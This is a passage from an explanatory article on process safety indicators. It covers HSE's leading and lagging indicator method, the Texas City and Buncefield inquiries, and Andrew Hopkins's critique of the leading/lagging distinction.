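Three of the nine lagging indicators count the same event, a product transfer that doesn't go as planned, and differ only in the cause. If an operator misreads an unclear instruction and opens the wrong valve, an investigator could blame the operator's competence or the procedure, and one careless judgement would make the wrong system look weak. HSE rejected the indicator for static electricity partly because the cause is hard to establish, and the same is true here. Managers should look at the total number of failed transfers as well as the number for each cause.

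### A quarter of invented figures for the alarms

HSE's example includes no site data, so the following figures are invented to show how managers might read the alarm indicators. Suppose 120 instruments and alarms are each due for one test in a quarter, and managers want a report if either leading indicator falls below 90%.

| Indicator | Invented figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading: tests completed on schedule | 114 of 120 | 95%, within tolerance |
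| Leading: repairs completed on schedule | 7 of 10 | 70%, outside tolerance |
| Lagging: failures in use or during testing | 5 in tests, 1 in use | 6 failures |

The failure in use happened while a ship was unloading. A high-level alarm did not sound, but an operator saw the level on a gauge and stopped the transfer before anything spilled.

The 95% for tests is a completion rate, so it doesn't show whether the alarms work. Five of the 114 devices tested (4.4%) failed. If the six untested devices are as likely to be faulty as the tested ones, there is about a 24% chance that at least one of them is. The risk could be higher if technicians skipped them because they were hard to reach or already giving trouble.

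The five failures may also have gone undetected for some time. A device tested every three months could have been out of action for almost all of that time before the test revealed it. If it was equally likely to fail on any day, it was out of action for six or seven weeks on average. A failure during testing therefore deserves attention even if nobody needed the device, because, as Hopkins notes, the plant has been running in a degraded state.

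It would be a mistake to read the lagging figure by itself. If technicians did only 60 tests in the next quarter and the devices failed at the same rate, they would find two or three faults instead of five because they had done fewer tests. The leading indicator would also drop to 50%, making the missed tests visible, which is a good reason to read the two together. Reporting the failure rate alongside the number of failures would also help.

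Managers should act first on the tanks that may have no working alarm. They should have the six missed tests and three overdue repairs done at once. Until then, nobody should fill the affected tanks without another safeguard, such as a person watching the level throughout. Each of the six failures also needs investigating.

The investigators should find out whether the alarm that failed in use was already waiting for repair. If it was, the site needs to do its repairs on time. If the alarm had passed its last test, doing more tests and repairs on schedule won't solve the problem, and the site may need a more reliable device, more frequent tests or a better test.

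The quality of the test matters because, as Hopkins warns, people can often do more of a safety activity by doing it less well. A technician in a hurry might press the test button on the alarm panel, which proves that the alarm can sound, but not check that the sensor in the tank responds to a rising level. The site would then complete more tests on schedule and find fewer faults, so both figures would improve while faulty sensors stayed in service. The site would discover a faulty sensor only when a tank was overfilling and the alarm failed to sound.

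## How did the Texas City inquiries take up the method?

After an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, two American inquiries into BP drew on HSE's work. Both reported early in 2007, soon after HSE published its guide. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated the causes of the explosion. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, examined how BP managed safety at all five of its US refineries.

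### The explosion

According to CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the accident happened while operators were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. An operator had closed the valve that should have let liquid out, and the crew pumped flammable hydrocarbons into the tower for more than three hours. The tower was 170 feet (52 metres) tall, but its level transmitter measured only a five-foot span near the bottom. The control room reading fell while the tower was overfilling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound.

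Liquid spilled into the pipe that ran from the top of the tower down its side to three relief valves. The weight of the liquid raised the pressure at the valves until they opened, and for six minutes they discharged into a drum whose vent stack was open to the air. The drum overfilled too, and liquid shot out of the stack. It evaporated into a cloud, which a backfire from an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contract workers and injured another 180 people. All of those killed were in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

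The refinery had started the unit even though staff had reported faults in the level indicator and other instruments. Overfilling was also routine. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the computer records for it.

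Each of those startups would have counted as a lagging event under the approach Travers recommends for filling tanks, because the liquid rose above its planned level, even though nothing escaped. The refinery's process safety team had planned to track departures from safe operating limits but had not begun before the explosion.

### What the refinery measured and rewarded

Texas City had some process safety indicators. The team tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and the closing of process safety actions, such as fixes from incident investigations. The refinery also recorded losses of containment. The CSB found that none of the team's indicators had affected bonuses or managers' performance contracts by the time of the explosion.

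| Measure | Result | Part of the bonus in 2003–04? |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | About a third of the industry average before the explosion | Yes, as the only safety measure |
| Losses of containment | 399 in 2002, 607 in 2004 | No |
| Process safety actions closed (target 90%) | 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 | No; BP removed it in 2003 |

Recorded losses of containment rose by 52% in two years. More reporting of leaks is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The site's business plan for 2005 warned that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences, and breakdowns and maintenance were keeping equipment out of service for longer.

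The closure of actions showed that people were falling behind with safety work, and the number of leaks showed that more material was escaping. The actions covered many different risk control systems, so the two measures were not a linked pair in HSE's sense, but both were easy to interpret.

The bonus scheme gave half its weight to cost and a tenth to safety, measured by the injury rate. A process safety indicator could therefore get much worse without reducing anyone's bonus. The refinery's process safety manager said the closure rate had fallen since BP took it out of the bonus formula. The timing is consistent with the bonus change causing the fall, but the refinery was also under pressure to cut costs, so the bonus change may not have been the main cause. Paying people for good results on an indicator can also distort the figures.

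The injury rate looked much better, and in July 2004 the site told BP's head of refining and marketing that it was the "best ever". Three people died at the site that year, but BP counted a death the same as any other recordable injury when calculating the rate.

BP's refining leaders heard about the process safety problems at a meeting in September 2004, where a presentation included the refinery's poor closure rate and classed the site as high risk. The site added the closure rate to its formal goals only in March 2005, shortly before the explosion. BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

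HSE found that managers at Grangemouth had no key indicators for loss of containment. Managers at Texas City did have the numbers, but nothing required anyone senior to act on them. BP's 90% target could have served as a tolerance in HSE's sense if missing it had led to a prompt decision.

The Baker panel also found that staff combined the refineries' figures as they passed them up the company, so formal reports to BP's refining and marketing division no longer showed each refinery separately. HSE's traffic-light scheme could have kept a bad result at one refinery visible.

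Some of the refinery's records were wrong, so better reporting would not have exposed everything. Staff ticked off critical steps in the startup procedure without completing them, and somebody had certified an out-of-date version of the procedure as current. A site that relied on its own paperwork would have counted this procedure as a success under HSE's example indicator.

### What the Baker panel took from HSE

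The CSB was worried enough to recommend in August 2005, long before it finished its own investigation, that BP set up an independent panel, and BP agreed. The 11 members included chemical engineers, a union safety specialist and Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They did not investigate the cause of the explosion. Over about a year, they and their staff visited the five refineries, interviewed managers and workers, surveyed the workforce and had consultants review process safety at each site.

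The panel reported in January 2007 that BP, like other companies, had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety before the explosion, and that this practice had "significantly hindered its perception of process risk". BP also had some more relevant figures, but apparently "did not understand or accept" what they showed about the risk of a major accident. The panel said BP could have learned many of these lessons from Grangemouth. The CSB found that several managers, including executives, knew little about what had happened there.

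In a chapter on measuring safety, the panel described HSE as "at the forefront" of developing process safety indicators. It cited the 2006 guide by name and mentioned dual assurance. The panel's examples of lagging indicators were unexpected losses of containment and failures of safety-critical instruments and alarms, both of which appear in HSE's chemical storage site example.

The panel had other influences besides HSE. The United Steelworkers, the main union in American refineries, had developed a process safety indicator in 1996. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, had released software for measuring process safety management in 2001 and was working on lists of leading indicators.

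The panel also used the terms differently from HSE. It wrote that a disadvantage of lagging indicators is that they "suggest corrective actions only after an accident". That isn't true of HSE's lagging indicators, which include an alarm that fails a routine test, or of the panel's own example of alarm failures. The panel described leading indicators as measures believed to be precursors of future safety performance, whereas HSE's definition depends on routine checks rather than on prediction. A growing number of small leaks may warn of a larger one, so it could be a leading indicator under the panel's definition, but it is a lagging indicator under HSE's. Hopkins later criticised the panel's use of these terms.

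In its seventh recommendation, the panel asked BP to develop, maintain and regularly update "an integrated set of leading and lagging performance indicators" for its US refineries. The recommendation is looser than dual assurance because it does not require linked pairs. A company could collect ten leading and ten lagging indicators that were unrelated to each other, and would then be unable to tell whether the work it measured had any effect on the results.

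The recommendation was more specific about who should use the indicators, listing the managers in charge of refining, BP's executives (including the group chief executive) and the board of directors. This addressed a problem at Texas City, where the team that followed the process safety figures had little power to act on them. A separate recommendation was for BP to strengthen accountability for process safety at every level of refining management.

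The panel also wanted BP to work with the CSB, other companies, unions and government agencies on a set of indicators that the whole industry could agree on.

### What the CSB recommended

The CSB's final report, published in March 2007, cited HSE's 2006 work and followed HSE's definitions more closely than the panel had. It used near misses, which do not require an accident, as its example of a lagging indicator.

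The CSB recommended that BP's board make sure senior executives use both leading and lagging indicators. It also asked the board to ensure that BP's refineries had an incident reporting programme that encouraged people to report without fear of retaliation. The two recommendations are linked because a lagging indicator is only as accurate as the reports it is based on. Of eight earlier releases from the vent stack at Texas City, three did not appear in any BP database, and BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

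In another recommendation, the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers to develop a national standard on process safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants. The standard was to include leading and lagging indicators "for nationwide public reporting" and others for use at individual sites. The CSB also wanted government, environmental groups, public interest groups and scientific experts on the committee that wrote it. This recommendation led to the API's Recommended Practice 754.

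Public reporting meant using indicators to compare refineries, a purpose they do not have in HSE's guide. Measures that each site chooses for itself are of limited use for this, since one site may count every drip from a flange and another only large spills. National figures need common definitions, even if these fit some sites less well.

The CSB also recommended that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, use process safety indicators to identify the sites at greatest risk and decide where to inspect. It suggested the closure rate for process safety actions as one indicator. OSHA had focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Between 1995 and the explosion, its federal inspectors did not carry out any planned comprehensive process safety inspections at oil refineries, though some state inspectors did.

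Although inspectors had no reason to worry about Texas City's injury rate, the falling rate at which it closed actions might have prompted an inspection. But if poor figures lead to inspections, sites have a reason to record actions as closed before fixing the problems, so inspectors would need to check the figures.

### What changed at BP

*Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's U.S. Refineries*, in Convenience Store News, reports that BP said it would adopt the panel's recommendations. BP had already made some changes. The panel, whose findings date from 2006, reported that BP was monitoring several leading and lagging process safety measures at corporate level and reviewing its indicators with outside experts. Corporate managers therefore had regular process safety figures to consider alongside injury rates.

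The panel said it "remains to be seen" whether BP's measures would work. It asked for an independent monitor to report to BP's board every year for at least five years, and for the board to report publicly on progress.

Even a clear improvement after 2006 would be hard to attribute to the indicators, because BP was making other changes, any of which could have reduced leaks by itself. It was giving authority over technical matters to an engineer at each refinery, who could appeal to a group director with the power to overrule the plant manager. It had announced more money and staff for the refineries and was changing its safety audits. The refinery at Whiting, Indiana, had begun to review its plans before every scheduled shutdown and startup.

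The number of recorded incidents would also be a poor guide in the first few years. If workers stopped fearing punishment and reported more, the count could rise while the refineries became safer. Someone assessing the reforms would need measures that depend less on willingness to report, such as equipment test results.

CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of the explosion, links Texas City to a later fatal release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. The refinery was one of the five the panel had studied. The accident alone doesn't show whether the refinery's indicators missed the danger or, as at Texas City, gave a warning that did not lead to enough action.

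## What indicators followed the Buncefield overfill?

The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot came less than nine months after the one at Texas City. Both began with liquid flowing into a vessel while the level reading was wrong. In response to Buncefield, British regulators and fuel companies built HSE's new guide into their standards for storing petrol.

### The overfill on 11 December 2005

Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd, a joint venture between Total and Chevron, operated the part of the depot where the accident began, and Total's employees ran it day to day. HSE and the Environment Agency, together the COMAH Competent Authority, investigated for over four years. They published their account of the underlying causes, *Buncefield*, after the criminal cases ended in July 2010.

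The petrol was going into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres and had two protections against overfilling. An automatic gauge measured the level, displayed it in the control room and sounded alarms at three heights. An independent high-level switch, set above those heights, should have sounded a final alarm and automatically closed the valves on the incoming pipelines.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
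| 18:50, 10 December | Petrol from a refinery in Essex begins to flow into Tank 912 by pipeline |
| 03:05, 11 December | The gauge sticks and the displayed level stops rising |
| By 05:37 | The tank is full and petrol spills from vents in its roof |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm button, which starts a firewater pump; the vapour explodes almost immediately |

All three gauge alarms depended on the same reading, which had frozen below the levels that would trigger them, so one fault disabled all three. The tank went on filling for another two and a half hours. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the pipeline's rate before a late increase, that would have added about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity. The switch, which was the last protection, was inoperable.

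The supervisors had few other ways of noticing. They had one screen for the gauge data, and the display for Tank 912 was behind several others. They could not see the flow rate in the pipeline, and nobody told them when it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. They also seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

The gauging system had a function that might have helped. Operators could enter the movement they expected in a tank, and the system could raise an alarm if the level did not change as expected, according to a paper published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The function does not appear to have been set up correctly for Tank 912 that night, and operators had not been using it properly.

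In the still air, the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public saw it and alerted staff. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by the time the cloud exploded, probably ignited by a spark from the firewater pump. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and lasted five days, and fuel and firefighting foam polluted the groundwater.

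The courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The judge blamed the failings more on slackness, inefficiency and complacency than on cost cutting.

### How the site dealt with the sticking gauge

The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times between 31 August 2005, when the tank came back into service after maintenance, and 11 December. Sometimes a supervisor freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, which staff called "stowing". At other times the site called in its contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody established why the gauge kept sticking.

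The site had an electronic defect log, but supervisors did not use it properly. The COMAH Competent Authority found that they logged only some faults, and that the log did not record the 14 failures. Supervisors were particularly likely to omit faults they could clear quickly. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge was failing, and Motherwell did not ask why it kept getting called out.

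The shift handover form covered only one of the site's three incoming pipelines, and not the one that filled Tank 912 that night. It also recorded the situation at the end of the shift, so a gauge that had stuck and been freed during the night might not appear on it.

The supervisors knew that the gauges were unreliable. They kept an alarm clock in the control room, which they sometimes used to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full, and one of them asked for a back-up high-level switch. People at the site therefore had the information that senior managers needed, but nobody had turned it into a figure those managers would see.

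### Why the switch did not work

The tank's original switch, from the early 1980s, was of a type that staff could not check. Motherwell installed a new one on 1 July 2004. Its manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had fitted it with a lever for testing, which had three positions:

- horizontal, for normal operation;
- raised, to test the alarm circuit without filling the tank;
- lowered, which had a use only when the switch was set up to detect low levels, and which disabled a switch set up to detect high ones.

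A padlock held the lever horizontal between tests. Without the padlock, a technician could leave the lever lowered, or the lever could fall on its own. TAV did not explain this to Motherwell or the site. Motherwell's staff, who apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, installed the switch without it.

The site tested the switch periodically. A technician would raise the lever to activate the alarm circuit, and the switch would pass. The lever then stayed unsecured, so a test that showed the circuit worked could also leave the switch disabled.

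The site had also operated tanks without working switches before. By the first week of April 2004, people knew that the old switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank for almost three months until the replacement arrived. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had earlier operated without a switch for at least nine months.

The two protections were supposed to be independent, and each became more important as the other became less reliable. The COMAH Competent Authority criticised managers for not considering the combined weakness. The site's audits missed it because they checked whether systems existed, not whether people used them or they worked.

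The investigators also found that the site had no adequate framework for setting process safety indicators. They believed that a few "relatively simple indicators" would have alerted managers to the problems behind the accident, but did not say which ones. HSE was both an investigator and the publisher of the indicator guide, so the claim is worth testing against the facts.

### What the investigation board recommended

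In February 2006, before the inquiry had finished, the regulators asked every operator of a COMAH fuel storage site to review the safety of its operations, according to the UK government's *The Buncefield Investigation*.

The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, set up the independent Major Incident Investigation Board under Lord Newton of Braintree. The board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* appeared in March 2007, the same month as the CSB's final report on Texas City. Its 25 recommendations started from the need to keep liquid inside the tanks and pipes.

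In its tenth recommendation, the Buncefield investigation said the fuel storage industry should agree with the regulators on "a system of leading and lagging performance indicators", and that the system should follow HSG254. The Baker panel had not asked BP to follow the guide.

Several other recommendations covered the data that indicators need. Sites should keep records of all fuel movements and of how their overfill protection operated, store copies off site and retain them for at least a year. The industry should collect data on overfills, spills, equipment failures and alarm defects, and look for trends. It should also investigate the root causes of failures in critical equipment, including those found during testing or maintenance.

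### What the 2009 standards asked of sites

Representatives of industry, trade unions and the regulators worked out how to do this. Their final report, the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), set minimum standards for sites storing large volumes of petrol. Sites had six months to compare themselves with the guidance and nine months to agree an improvement plan with the regulators.

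The group asked each site to develop "an integrated set of leading and lagging performance indicators" and to run a suitable programme of active monitoring. It summarised HSE's six steps and supplied a worked example, but it did not prescribe one set for every site. It looked to the American standard that the CSB had called for to provide a common approach across countries. A British trade association joined the committee writing that standard.

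The group said a petrol tank should have an overfill protection system that is separate from its gauge and preferably automatic. It also said staff should stop filling before the first high-level alarm sounds, and should not use that alarm to control routine filling. At Buncefield, supervisors had relied on the alarms to tell them when to stop. They sometimes let the level pass the second alarm, less often the third, and occasionally let it rise higher still.

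Sites should also record every demand on the protection system (each time it has to act), how the system performed, any false trips and any failures found in testing. The group's list of useful records includes high-level alarms, alarm faults, overrides of safety systems and communication failures between the sender and receiver of fuel. A site with these records could compile most of the lagging indicators that HSE's method would require.

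#### The worked example

The example is a fuel terminal that receives deliveries by pipeline and by ship. It first appeared in 2007 in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report of an earlier task group, BSTG. HSE's chemical storage example has a set of indicators for each risk control system, but this one has a set for each way the plant could fail. It covers 11 types of failure and selects eight for monitoring. The table below shows those that concern overfilling, transfers and maintenance.

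| What could go wrong | Lagging indicator | Leading indicators | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfilling a storage tank | Times a tank is filled above safe operating limits | Times checks of spare tank space are not done correctly before a transfer; times inspection and maintenance of the gauging system is not done as often as required | Yes |
| Excess pressure while unloading a ship | Times pressure in the line exceeds 10 bar | Times ship-to-shore checks are not completed correctly; times a ship fails to meet any item | Yes |
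| Leak while unloading a ship | Times fuel leaks into the water | Times inspection and maintenance of the unloading arms is late; times ship-to-shore checks are not completed correctly | Yes |
| High pressure during a pipeline delivery | Deliveries in which pressure in the terminal's pipes exceeds 5 bar | Observations of staff at work done on time; inspection and maintenance of a control loop done on schedule | No |
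| Leak while loading a road tanker | Leaks during loading, or of more than 1 litre afterwards | Percentage of observations in which drivers are not following procedures; percentage of trucks failing inspection | Yes |
| Leaks from pumps | Detectable leaks caused by seal failure | Vibration checks done on schedule; resulting repairs not completed | Yes |
| Corrosion of tanks | Tanks found at or below minimum metal thickness | Water drained from tanks on schedule; tanks overdue for inspection | Yes |
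| Subsidence of tanks | Tanks with adverse distortion or movement | Tanks inspected on schedule; corrective actions completed on time | No |

The overfilling indicator improves on HSE's example, which has no separate count of overfilled tanks. It also counts overfills that cause no spill, as Travers recommends. The usefulness of the count depends on where a site sets the limit. If Buncefield had set the limit at the second alarm, the supervisors' normal practice would have produced regular lagging events.

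The example has a surprising gap for guidance written after Buncefield. Neither of its leading indicators for overfilling covers the independent high-level switch, and the group doesn't name the switch among the critical elements from which it derived them. The group says elsewhere that these switches may sit unused for years and develop hidden faults, so sites must test them periodically. A terminal that copied the table would have no indicator to show whether it was doing these tests.

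The leading indicator for the gauge counts late maintenance, not faults. The gauge at Buncefield began sticking just after the tank came back from maintenance, so the count could have stayed at zero all autumn. The pipeline indicators concern pressure and would not have revealed that supervisors were losing track of flow rates.

Like HSE's example, the table has no tolerances. One of its lagging indicators, static discharges, also can't be used because the group noted that they are "not detectable".

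#### Later guidance

The regulators later wrote guides for their own inspectors. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* lists one on key performance indicators and another on following up Buncefield. The Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF), in which companies and regulators work together, produced guidance on environmental risk, which addresses the pollution side of Buncefield, not the monitoring of gauges and switches. An article in the Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Buncefield* (2025), a twentieth-anniversary issue, calls the CDOIF guidance "a welcome consequence" of the accident.

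### A reconstruction: HSE's indicators applied to Tank 912

The pairs below were drawn up with hindsight. HSE had not published its guide when the tank overflowed, and the investigators did not carry out this exercise. The indicators are the ones HSE chose for instruments and alarms at the example chemical storage site in its guide, applied separately to the gauge and the switch.

The desired safety outcomes are that the gauge shows the true level whenever fuel is moving and that the switch automatically stops the filling if fuel reaches the set height.

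| Indicator | Likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Gauge** | | |
| Leading: tests done on schedule | Unknown, perhaps good | The tank had just come back from maintenance |
| Leading: repairs done on schedule | Good if freeing the gauge counted as a repair; poor if someone had to find the cause | Staff often freed it quickly, but nobody found the cause |
| Lagging: failures in use or testing | Red | 14 failures in 102 days |
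| **Switch** | | |
| Leading: tests done on schedule | Probably good | The site tested it periodically |
| Leading: repairs done on schedule | Red from April to June 2004, then good | The tank had no working switch for almost three months |
| Lagging: failures in use or testing | One known failure in spring 2004, then probably none until the explosion | The new switch could pass its test and then be left disabled |

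#### The gauge would have given a warning

The lagging indicator for the gauge would have turned red well before the explosion, because at least one calendar month must have had three or more of the 14 failures, however they were spread. If the leading indicators were good, this would mean under HSE's method that the control was ineffective. That was correct, since the gauge kept failing even though staff were dealing with each fault.

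This depends on the site counting the gauge's failures. An indicator compiled from the defect log would have missed them, and the low figure might have reassured managers. Motherwell's call-out records would have been a better source, though they would have left out the times when supervisors freed the gauge themselves. For a full count, supervisors would have had to record every failure, including those that took a minute to fix.

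The figure would also have needed to identify the tank. HSE's example counts failures across all safety-critical instruments, so a site total of 14 could mean that 14 gauges each failed once. Managers needed to know that a single gauge was failing about once a week.

It is less certain that a red indicator would have led to action. The operations manager was overworked and had offered to resign shortly before the accident because of the pressure. Total's head office was not providing the engineering support it was supposed to. The joint venture's board met only twice a year, so a fault that developed over three months could easily have fallen between meetings. Under HSE's method, managers should respond to a red indicator, but they need time and engineering support to do so.

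#### The switch probably would not have

The switch's indicators would have been red in spring 2004, when the tank was in use without a working switch. A manager who saw that might have stopped people filling the tank, or at least asked how many other tanks lacked a working switch. But the new switch would have cleared the red result in July, 17 months before the explosion.

From then on, the indicators would probably have looked good, because technicians were doing the tests, the switch was passing them and nobody knew of any repairs it needed. More frequent testing would have improved the leading indicator, but each test was another chance to leave the lever in the wrong position. Managers who saw a red indicator for the gauge and a green one for the switch might reasonably have concluded that the switch still protected the tank.

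HSE advises a wider review when one system has trouble, and following that advice would have offered the best chance of a different outcome at Buncefield. Repeated gauge failures should have led someone to ask what else would stop an overfill and whether it worked. The reviewer would have needed to find out from TAV how the switch worked and then check the position of its lever, since another routine test would not have answered the question.

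A more useful leading indicator would have been the percentage of switches that a second person found locked in the working position after a test. It follows from HSE's question about which activities people must do correctly every time, and it would have been easy to collect. But nobody at the site knew what the padlock was for, so a team there could not have thought of it. The investigators' claim about simple indicators is therefore convincing for the gauge but much less so for the switch.

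After the accident, TAV added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal, so technicians could no longer disable the switch by leaving the lever down. Sites with the new design therefore did not need to measure whether technicians had done this.

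## Is the distinction between leading and lagging indicators sound?

HSE's method depends on distinguishing leading from lagging indicators. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, examined HSE's guide and the Baker panel's report and concluded that neither uses the terms consistently. He first made the argument in a working paper in May 2007. The journal Safety Science published it in 2009 and invited researchers and practitioners to reply. *Safety Performance Indicators* (Delatour, Laclémence and colleagues, 2014) reports that twenty contributions followed, and that they showed how differently people in the field understood the same terms.

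### Three types of indicator and three ways to label them

Hopkins sorts the indicators in HSE's guide by what they measure:

- Type A is safety activity, such as the proportion of alarm tests that staff complete on schedule.
- Type B is the failures that this activity finds, such as the proportion of alarms that fail during a test.
- Type C is failures in use, such as the number of alarms that stay silent when a tank is overfilling.

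He then compares three ways HSE decides whether an indicator is leading or lagging. In one formal definition, leading indicators reveal holes in a control "discovered during routine checks", and lagging indicators reveal holes discovered after an incident. This definition covers failures in tests (B) and failures in use (C), but it excludes the number of tests done (A) because that number does not reveal a hole in a control.

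HSE follows a different rule in its examples and counts both types as leading. Its two leading indicators for inspection and maintenance are the share of maintenance actions completed on time (A) and the share of equipment that performs to specification when inspected (B).

HSE also describes leading indicators as measures of inputs and lagging indicators as measures of outcomes. For an alarm, the input is testing and the outcome is an alarm that works. An alarm that doesn't work is therefore a failed outcome, whether it fails in a test or in an emergency. HSE follows this rule for alarms, where its lagging indicator counts failures both in tests and in use.

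| Type of indicator | By the formal definition | By most of the examples | By input and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safety activity | Not classified | Leading | Leading |
| B. Failures found by that activity | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| C. Failures in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

The empty cell is the less serious problem, because elsewhere the guide defines a leading indicator as a check that people are carrying out key activities as intended, which covers type A. The conflict over type B remains, and it affects the figures managers see. Suppose two sites each have five alarms fail in tests and one fail in use. The site that classifies by outcome reports six lagging failures, while the site that follows the formal definition reports one. A director comparing them could think the first site was much worse, even though the alarms at both were in the same condition.

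Hopkins sees some logic in both ways of classifying type B. Grouping it with type A keeps what a site learns through its own routine work apart from what incidents reveal. Grouping it with type C also makes sense, because in both cases the plant was running with a defective control. He objects that HSE switches between the two. He also calls the guide innovative, because it defines leading and lagging separately for each control, and says it shows "admirably" how to monitor whether controls work.

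### What the Baker panel meant by "lagging"

The Baker panel's report contains a more damaging confusion, in a passage that blames BP for relying on lagging, after-the-fact indicators instead of leading, predictive ones. Hopkins replies that BP's main indicator, injuries that kept people away from work, was a poor guide to process safety because it measured personal safety. BP would have learned no more about its distillation tower from a leading indicator of personal safety, such as the share of handrails inspected on time.

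The panel's advice supports Hopkins. The panel wanted BP to adopt a composite count of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries, all of which are lagging indicators. Hopkins writes that the panel was "perfectly happy with lag indicators" if they were of the right kind.

He finds that the panel used "lagging" in several senses. Sometimes it meant harm, such as injuries and property damage, but the panel's examples also included alarm failures, which may harm nobody. Defining it as any failure doesn't work either, because people in the field don't usually call it a lagging event when staff ignore a procedure or a process drifts outside its safe limits. Nobody has explained which failures count as lagging. HSE's own specialists would include unusually early ones, since Travers counts a tank filled slightly above its planned level as a lagging event.

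The panel also said that lagging indicators come too late to show how well a company is managing safety now. Hopkins thinks they can show this if the events they count happen often enough to form a meaningful rate. Texas City was recording hundreds of losses of containment a year, and a lasting fall in that number would have been good evidence that its safety management was improving.

### Why the right measure changes with scale

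This test gives different results for an industry, a company and a site, which Hopkins calls the "zoom effect". A regulator can use the number of deaths across an industry to judge whether safety is improving. But a single site may go for years without a death, so its managers need to count something more frequent.

The following invented figures show the effect. Suppose an industry has 500 similar sites and one company owns 20 of them.

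| Event | Average at each site | Industry, per year | Company, per year | Site, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major fire | One in 50 years | 10 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Loss of containment | 6 a year | 3,000 | 120 | 6 |
| Tank filled above its planned level | 40 a year | 20,000 | 800 | 40 |

Major fires are frequent enough to track across the industry, but too rare at a single site to reveal much about its risk. A site at average risk has about a 90% chance of going five years without one. If its risk doubled, the chance would still be about 82%, so managers could not tell from a fire-free record that the risk had changed.

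BP's internal investigation of Texas City, led by John Mogford, reached a similar view. It preferred leading indicators because catastrophes are rare, but would also accept "lagging indicators of relevant, more frequent incidents". Hopkins takes this to mean that how often the measured events occur matters, rather than whether the indicator is called leading or lagging.

A regulator has plenty of events to count, but indicators for a whole industry have to be generic, as Travers notes in his testimony to the CSB. A site can choose indicators that measure exactly what it needs to know, but it may have very few events to count.

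### Moving upstream only as far as necessary

Hopkins thinks failures in use (type C) are the best evidence for a site to track, because each one brings the plant closer to an accident. If they happen often enough to calculate a rate, the top priority is to reduce it. If they don't, the site should "move upstream" towards earlier events and safety activities, but "only so far as is necessary to identify countable occurrences".

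His example is Chinese coal mining, which he says was killing well over 10,000 miners a year. If the industry responded with more safety audits, people with no other information would reasonably think that safety had improved. But if the death rate stayed the same, they would have to conclude that it hadn't, however many audits had been done.

Hopkins doesn't say how many events are needed for a meaningful rate. The invented site above averages six losses of containment a year. If these happen independently, the site has about a 15% chance of recording nine or more in a year even if nothing has changed, so managers shouldn't read much into a 50% rise. For tanks filled above their planned level, chance alone would produce a 50% rise, from 40 to 60, well under 1% of the time.

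A site can therefore get a usable rate by counting smaller failures instead of switching to safety activities. Slides from UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, recommend choosing the "lowest detectable event", such as overfilling, excess pressure or low flow, and setting the indicator at the earliest deviation. Travers gives similar advice on filling tanks. Managers then have more events to count and can still see whether the control works, provided that the small failures have something in common with the large ones. A drop in small leaks from worn pump seals, for example, is little evidence about the risk of overfilling a tank.

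Some controls rarely have to act. The independent switch on a petrol tank may not be needed for years, and its first failure in use could lead to the accident it was meant to prevent. A site can't wait for enough of these failures to calculate a rate, so it has to rely on tests. For controls that act more often, a site still needs to count demands as well as failures. Three alarm failures in ten demands are far more worrying than three in 300, and a year with fewer deliveries could reduce the number of failures without making any alarm more reliable.

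Other warnings are too unusual to count. In an incident before the explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, equipment became abnormally cold, and Hopkins says the company should have treated this as a warning. It would have made a poor indicator, because nobody could have worked out a rate from such an odd event. Companies need a way to report and investigate such warnings separately from their indicators.

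Hopkins adds that the companies he studied were already choosing indicators in this practical way. They tracked late maintenance, plant trips, alarm rates, failures in tests, leaks and bypassed safety devices, without systematically using the words "leading" and "lagging".

### The replies

*Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (Mazri, 2024), from the French industrial risk institute INERIS, reviews the whole exchange and is the most useful guide to the replies. Mazri separates contributors who defended the distinction from those who wanted to discuss something else.

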